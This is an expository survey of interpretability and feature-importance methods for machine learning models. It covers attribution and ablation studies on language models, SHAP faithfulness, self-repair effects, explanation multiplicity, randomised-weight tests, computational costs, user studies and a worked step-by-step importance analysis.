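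Patching requires a separate run for each component. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all components from two ordinary runs and one backward pass. For each component, it multiplies the difference between the component's values in the two runs by the gradient of the output with respect to that component. Jantsch and colleagues tested how well their fast method, layer-wise target propagation, matches exact patching. They scored all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a task in which the model completes a sentence with the right name. The two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation over all the heads was only 0.39, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and noise could easily change their order.

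A component can be important without containing the information an analyst expects. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave the small language model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct option by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions, the preference hardly changed, because these neurons had nearly the same values for every question. This second test suggests something the comparison with random neurons could not reveal, that the model relies on a constant signal from the selected neurons. There is no evidence in the experiment that they store the answer.

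### SHAP scores for learned features

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes their importance scores hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Steering means changing the value of one of these learned features while the model runs to change its output.

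Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP scores predict the effects of steering. They ran film reviews through GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, and used a sparse autoencoder to represent one layer's activations as 32,768 learned features. They trained a linear classifier on these features to predict whether a review was positive, which it did with 76% accuracy, and used SHAP to explain the classifier's output. Then they steered 116 features that the classifier used and that were active in at least 5% of reviews, and measured how much steering each one changed GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

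| Score | Correlation with the size of the steering effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, averaged over reviews | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| The classifier's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP values therefore only weakly predicted how much a learned feature mattered, and did not predict whether it made GPT-2 more positive or more negative. Results were similar when a small neural network replaced the linear classifier. For that network, SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of gradient × input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, so their agreement was poor evidence that they predicted the effects of steering.

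Averaging probably explains much of the failure to predict direction. For a linear classifier, the average SHAP score is the learned feature's weight times the difference between the feature's mean in the scored reviews and its mean in the background sample. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so the sign of that difference is largely due to chance. SHAP scores for single reviews avoid this problem. When the researchers removed active features one at a time, these scores had an average correlation of 0.144 with the direction of the effect, compared with −0.311 for the averaged scores.

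There is also a gap between the SHAP scores, which describe the classifier, and the steering effects, which are changes in GPT-2. SHAP is exact for a linear classifier, so the low correlations do not come from errors in calculating the scores. GPT-2 may use the learned features differently from a classifier trained on top of them. The study covers only one model, layer and task, but the same gap arises whenever someone uses an explanation of a classifier to draw conclusions about the model underneath.

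Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a clause expressing an opinion, local SHAP scores 79% of the time ranked a learned feature whose activity had changed above one whose activity had not. When they deleted the one word that expressed an opinion, the figure was 52%, about the same as guessing. They suggest that a deletion may change many learned features slightly, with no single change large enough to detect.

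### Backups and counterweights

Removing a component can also give a misleading measure of its importance. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers switched off one attention layer in a language model that was recalling facts, another layer compensated by increasing its own effect. The paper raises the question of whether the answer should then be attributed to the first layer or to the parts that replaced it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same behaviour after removing single attention heads, though the compensation was incomplete and varied a lot.

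Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts do not switch on in response to damage. They studied how four language models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of just removing the core neurons' signal, the researchers changed its strength λ in steps, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (reversed). The contribution of a later component r followed a straight line:

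E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

If γ_r is negative, the component is a counterweight, which pushes harder against the verdict when the core signal is stronger. Suppose the core signal adds 4 points to the score for the right verdict and a counterweight subtracts 1. Removing the core signal also removes the counterweight's subtraction, so the score falls by only 3 points. An analyst who compares only the runs with and without the signal may think the counterweight repaired some of the damage, although it followed the same rule in both.

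Of the 81 later components the researchers tested, 68 responded reliably in this way, 52 as counterweights and 16 by reinforcing the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at other strengths well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. The researchers had chosen components linked to words for truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights may be different among other components.

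Separate groups of neurons can also each change an answer on their own. In a second study, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. He selected 12 neurons for each question and overwrote them with their values from a simpler question that asks only for the country. In 28 of 32 cases across three small models, the model then ranked the intermediate answer, such as France, above the final one. Overwriting random neurons never had this effect.

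Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. The smallest subset that could switch the answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, at least two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch the answer alone. Changing all 12 neurons therefore does change the answer, but it is misleading to describe them as a single unit that the answer depends on. Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after looking at some of the data.

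### Many explanations for one network

Even a complete search of a tiny network may not identify its algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or. They checked every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, and found 85 that computed exclusive-or perfectly on their own. An interpretation of a circuit assigns each neuron a logic gate consistent with that neuron's values. The average circuit had 536 valid interpretations.

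The researchers also searched in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for exclusive-or and looking for neurons that could stand for the algorithms' intermediate steps. They counted a match as perfect if overwriting the neurons always had the same effect as overwriting the corresponding steps. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. So even though they could read and overwrite every number in this network, they could not determine which of the two algorithms it used.

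When the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations found by searching for circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network to compute up to four logic gates at once reduced this number. Large models have to perform many tasks, so they may have fewer explanations than their size suggests, but nobody can list all their circuits to check.

Studies of larger models disagree about how much the ambiguity matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but they computed the same function and were interchangeable, so the choice among them would make little practical difference. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that reasonable changes to the analysis also produced different circuits, but these were not interchangeable. Two careful analysts could reach different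 conclusions about how a model works.

### Plausible explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for testing many places at once. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) show that methods for explaining AI can produce similar results. They replaced the weights of BERT, a language model, with random numbers and then gave it film reviews. A simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity could still tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance.

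They propose a statistical test that extends the random-weight checks of saliency maps to any method of explanation:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and calculate T, a measure of how well the explanation fits. For importance scores, T could be their correlation with the measured effects of interventions.
2. Randomise the network's weights, apply the same method, and calculate T again. Repeat this B times.
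3. Calculate the p-value:

p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1)

The experiments with BERT used 20 random networks, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048. A layer of the trained network could pass at the 5% level only by beating all 20. Every layer did better than guessing on the sentiment of film reviews, but none passed the test. On parts of speech, only the middle layers passed.

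Méloux and colleagues call ruling out such artifacts "a very low bar". A method that clears it has found something that depends on training, but its explanation may still be one of many that fit equally well.

### Whether an explanation has to give the true mechanism

Many researchers still aim to find the mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the field's aim as understanding the computations behind a network's capabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that an explanation should show both what information a model represents and how the model transforms and combines it.

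A strong argument for understanding how a model computes its answer is that nobody can test a large model on every input. Suppose one program can add any two numbers, while another has stored only the sums that a tester will try. Both pass the test, and the importance scores calculated from those sums are the same for both programs. Someone who knew how each program works could predict that only the first will get a sum right if it wasn't in the test.

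Others argue that an explanation need only support prediction and control. In the salmon paper, Méloux and colleagues write that a network has no single correct explanation. They ask researchers to specify which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. Those choices objectively determine which explanation has the smallest error, although there may be ties. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering to work on specific safety problems and measure its progress on test tasks.

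In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a reader objects that the uses of basic understanding are nearly impossible to foresee. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. This is a good reason for some researchers to keep studying mechanisms without a particular use in mind, but it does not help them choose between two explanations that fit equally well.

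The addition example also shows that the two goals overlap, because an explanation that predicts the programs' answers to new sums has to capture the difference between storing and adding. But if two proposed mechanisms make the same predictions for every input and every intervention, no experiment can distinguish them. Méloux and colleagues note a similar case in physics in their exclusive-or paper. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics use different terms but predict the same results, and physicists use both.

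## What an importance analysis costs and how to use it as a first step

Every importance score takes computing time, and someone then has to check it, explain it and decide what to do about it. On a data table of ordinary size, the fastest methods finish in seconds, while the slowest would take months.

### Counting the model runs

Suppose an analyst has a model with 20 features and 10,000 held-out rows. Permutation importance with 10 shuffles per feature takes 20 × 10,000 × 10 = 2 million predictions, plus 10,000 to compute the original loss. The Shapley methods in the table below fill in missing features from 100 background rows.

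| Method | Work for one prediction | Work for all 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | (global only) | 2 million predictions |
| Conditional importance | (global only) | 2 million predictions, plus fitting the replacement distributions |
| LOCO | (global only) | 20 training runs and 200,000 predictions |
| SAGE with 100 random orders | (global only) | About 2 billion predictions |
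| Exact marginal Shapley values | About 105 million predictions | About 1 trillion predictions |
| Kernel SHAP with 2,000 coalitions | 200,000 predictions | 2 billion predictions |
| LIME with 5,000 altered copies | 5,000 predictions | 50 million predictions |
| Gradient | 1 gradient | 10,000 gradients |
| Integrated gradients with 20 to 300 steps | 20 to 300 gradients | 200,000 to 3 million gradients |

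If the model makes 100,000 predictions per second, permutation importance takes 20 seconds and SAGE takes about five and a half hours. Exact Shapley values take 17 minutes for one row and four months for all of them. How long LOCO takes depends mainly on the training time. At five minutes per run, one run for each of the 20 features takes an hour and 40 minutes. If training involves randomness, Burk and colleagues recommend several runs per feature, and ten per feature would take almost 17 hours.

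Exact Shapley values are slow to compute because 20 features form 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 coalitions. SAGE samples coalitions instead. Each random order of the features adds 20 evaluations, and the empty coalition is evaluated only once, so 100 orders require 2,001 evaluations. Sampling introduces random error, and halving it takes four times as many orders. An analyst can also score fewer rows. Using 1,000 rows instead of 10,000 cuts the work by 90% but roughly triples the error from the choice of rows.

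A single run of a large language model can take a second or more, so analysts usually explain one response at a time. For a document of 100 paragraphs, deleting one paragraph at a time takes 100 runs, while fitting a formula to the results of random deletions, as ContextCite does, may take only a few dozen.

Fraud-detection systems may need an explanation within milliseconds. To meet this need, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* trained separate networks to output Shapley values directly. After training, explaining a prediction takes one pass through a network. The networks' top feature matched the one from a long Kernel SHAP calculation 80% of the time for marginal values and 63% for conditional values.

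### What Tree SHAP saves, and where exact calculation becomes intractable

Tree SHAP avoids running the model on every coalition. Its running time is proportional to the number of rows, the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the square of the trees' depth. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) reports timings on 1,000 rows for the version in XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees. It took 0.003 seconds for a small model of Californian house prices and 52 seconds for a model with 10,000 deep trees that classifies pictures of clothing. For 10,000 rows, these times would be about 0.03 seconds and nine minutes.

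Their own algorithm was 1.06 to 10.6 times as fast on an ordinary processor, and XGBoost's developers have adopted it. Suppose each of the other features is known with probability p. A feature's average contribution is then a polynomial in p, and averaging this polynomial over all p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value. The algorithm can compute this average exactly from eight well-chosen values of p if no path through a tree uses more than 16 different features. In tests on deeper trees, eight values were still enough to reach the precision of the computer's arithmetic. The older algorithm accumulates rounding errors in trees deeper than 32 levels, so its scores no longer add up correctly.

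Both algorithms weight each branch by the number of training rows that reach it, so two trees that make identical predictions can get different scores. Using a background dataset avoids this problem, but the computation grows with the number of explained rows times the number of background rows. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) estimates that the standard SHAP package would take several days on a large fraud dataset, even with shallow trees, if the whole training set were used as background. The paper's algorithm was 33 times as fast as the best earlier one for trees of depth 12, and 162 times as fast at depth 15.

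For some models, nobody knows a way to compute exact Shapley values that stays fast as the number of features grows. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) sorts models and versions of Shapley values by difficulty. Exact marginal values can be computed in polynomial time for linear models, single trees and tree ensembles that predict a number. For the same models, computing conditional values is NP-hard if the distribution comes directly from the rows of a dataset. This means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found an algorithm that is fast in every case.

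The difficulty of calculating Shapley values also depends on which output is explained. If a forest outputs the class with the most votes, the calculation is NP-hard even with a single fixed baseline. Explaining a numerical output, such as the average probability over the trees, makes the marginal version tractable again. For neural networks, the calculation is hard even with a single baseline. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) found an exception among binarized networks, a simplified type whose numbers can take only two values. Exact calculation is efficient if the network's width and sparsity are both fixed, but limiting the depth alone does not make it efficient.

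These results describe how the work grows in the worst case. An exact calculation may still be feasible for one prediction with 20 features, which takes 105 million runs according to the table. With 60 features there are more than a billion billion coalitions, so someone explaining a neural network would have to sample them.

### What people get from the scores

Users of explanation methods more often have trouble checking and understanding the results than getting enough computing resources or data. For *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used these methods. Of the respondents, 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same share had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to users. A lack of computing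 resources or data was reported by 29.4%.

More respondents had used feature attribution (70.6%) than any other type of method, and between them they named 16 techniques. The most common reason for choosing a method was that it was easy to implement or well documented (52.9%), followed by its popularity (47.1%). Only 29.4% cited rigorous research. Almost a quarter had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and most of these people assumed the explanations were right because the results matched their expectations. Even so, 44.1% said the explanations had helped significantly, and another 32.4% said they had helped moderately.

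In a sample this small, 44.1% is 15 people, and the 95% interval would run from about 29% to 61% even if the respondents had been a random sample. They were not a random sample, since about 70% worked in academia, and Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. The answers about choosing, checking and benefiting from explanations also cover methods other than feature attribution.

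More than half of the respondents wanted explanations to increase trust, but trust can increase without decisions improving. The experiment in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* measured both trust and decision quality. In the experiment, 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases involving health, lending, income and card fraud, and judged whether each was a risk. For each case, they saw either the model's score alone or the score with the four largest attributions from one of eight versions of Shapley values and short written reasons.

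None of the eight versions changed accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Compared with no explanation, they multiplied the odds of a correct decision by between 0.76 and 1.19. But three versions, including the conditional one, raised the odds that people gave a higher confidence rating by about 50% to 60%. The study could have missed a moderate benefit to accuracy, because the 95% interval for the most promising version's odds ratio runs from about 0.8 to 1.7.

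Explanations can help when they contain something people would otherwise miss. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments in which people worked with a model's predictions. All three types of explanation made people more accurate at detecting deceptive texts, but when people judged a text's sentiment, the explanations added little to what they could already see. The paper suggests testing people without explanations first, to find out what information they lack.

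A comparison with random scores is also useful, because without one an importance method can seem more helpful than it is. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 people which of two models would predict Airbnb prices more accurately. People were right 61.6% of the time with SHAP scores and 54.8% with random ones. In the half of the experiment that used eight additional features, the figures were 69.5% and 60.2%. Random scores contain no information about the models, so 60.2% is surprisingly high. Dinu and colleagues suspect that some people chose the model with the smaller displayed error, which was the right answer in six of the ten examples.

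### A first analysis, step by step

In the simulated data from Burk and colleagues, the outcome is 2x₁ + x₃ plus noise, and the features x₂ and x₄ have no effect. These known effects make the data suitable for a worked example. An analyst who did not know them could proceed as follows.

The first step is to state the question. Permutation importance addresses which features the model relies on, and conditional importance addresses which ones it could do without.

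**2. The next step is to check accuracy on new data.** In one run, a random forest had a squared error of about 0.07 on held-out rows. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 5, and noise accounts for 0.04, so the forest learned nearly everything it could. If its error had been close to 5, the analyst should have improved the model before ranking the features.

**3. Inspect the correlations.** The correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 0.8, so they may share credit. In many of Cickovic and Serafino's simulations, correlations weaker than that pushed some of the three most important features far down the ranking or out of the top ten. Cickovic and Serafino recommend grouping related features and reporting a score for each group, though defining the groups can become a research task of its own when many columns are correlated.

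**4. Run one cheap method and one conditional method.** The scores are increases in the forest's squared error:

| Feature | Permutation importance | Conditional importance |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 6.67 | 3.06 |
| x₂ | 0.15 | 0.004 |
| x₃ | 1.82 | 1.87 |
| x₄ | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |

The score for x₁ falls by more than half in the second column because x₂ contains much of the same information. The score for x₃ hardly changes, since x₃ is independent of the other features. The forest uses x₂ a little, but x₂ adds almost nothing once x₁ is known.

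**5. Retraining several times.** It is reasonable to retrain the model on about 15 random splits of the data. Burk and colleagues trained boosted trees on ten splits and measured importance as the fall in R² when a feature was shuffled. This fall can exceed 1 if shuffling makes the predictions worse than always guessing the average. The corrected 95% intervals were 1.56 to 1.69 for x₁ and 0.36 to 0.40 for x₃, so x₁ clearly ranks higher. If the order had changed between models, the analyst could have averaged the scores and reported a tie.

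**6. Test the leading features directly.** The analyst can raise x₁ by 0.5 in the held-out rows, keep the other columns fixed and rerun the model. If the forest has learned the formula well, its predictions should rise by about 1 on average. The same change to x₂ should have little effect. Changes to the features should be small, because among rows with the same x₂, the standard deviation of x₁ is only 0.6. Raising x₁ by 3 would create rows unlike any in the training data.

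Step 6 changes only the entries in a table, so the analyst needs an experiment to find out whether changing x₁ in the world would change the outcome. Finding out how the model computes its answer requires an analysis of its internal components.

**7. Report the choices along with the scores.** Sarpong and Commey list five choices that can determine a local attribution: what it means for a feature to be missing, the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing credit back through a network. Few methods involve all five. A report on any importance analysis should include:

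- the question, and the output or loss that the scores describe;
- the model's accuracy on new data;
- the method and software version, and for SHAP, whether the values are marginal or conditional;
- the baseline or background rows, and the distribution of any replacement values;
- strong correlations and any groups of features;
- the number of repeats and retrained models, with a measure of uncertainty;
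- the results of direct tests, including any that contradicted the scores.

A short paragraph could report the main findings for the simulated data: "Shuffling x₁ raised a random forest's squared error on held-out rows, initially about 0.07, by an average of 6.67 over ten shuffles. Replacing x₁ with values that fit the other features, under an assumed joint normal distribution, raised the error by 3.06 (standard error 0.10). x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁ and added no detectable information. x₁ also ranked first and x₃ second in boosted trees trained on ten splits. No experiment has tested whether changing any of these features would change the outcome."
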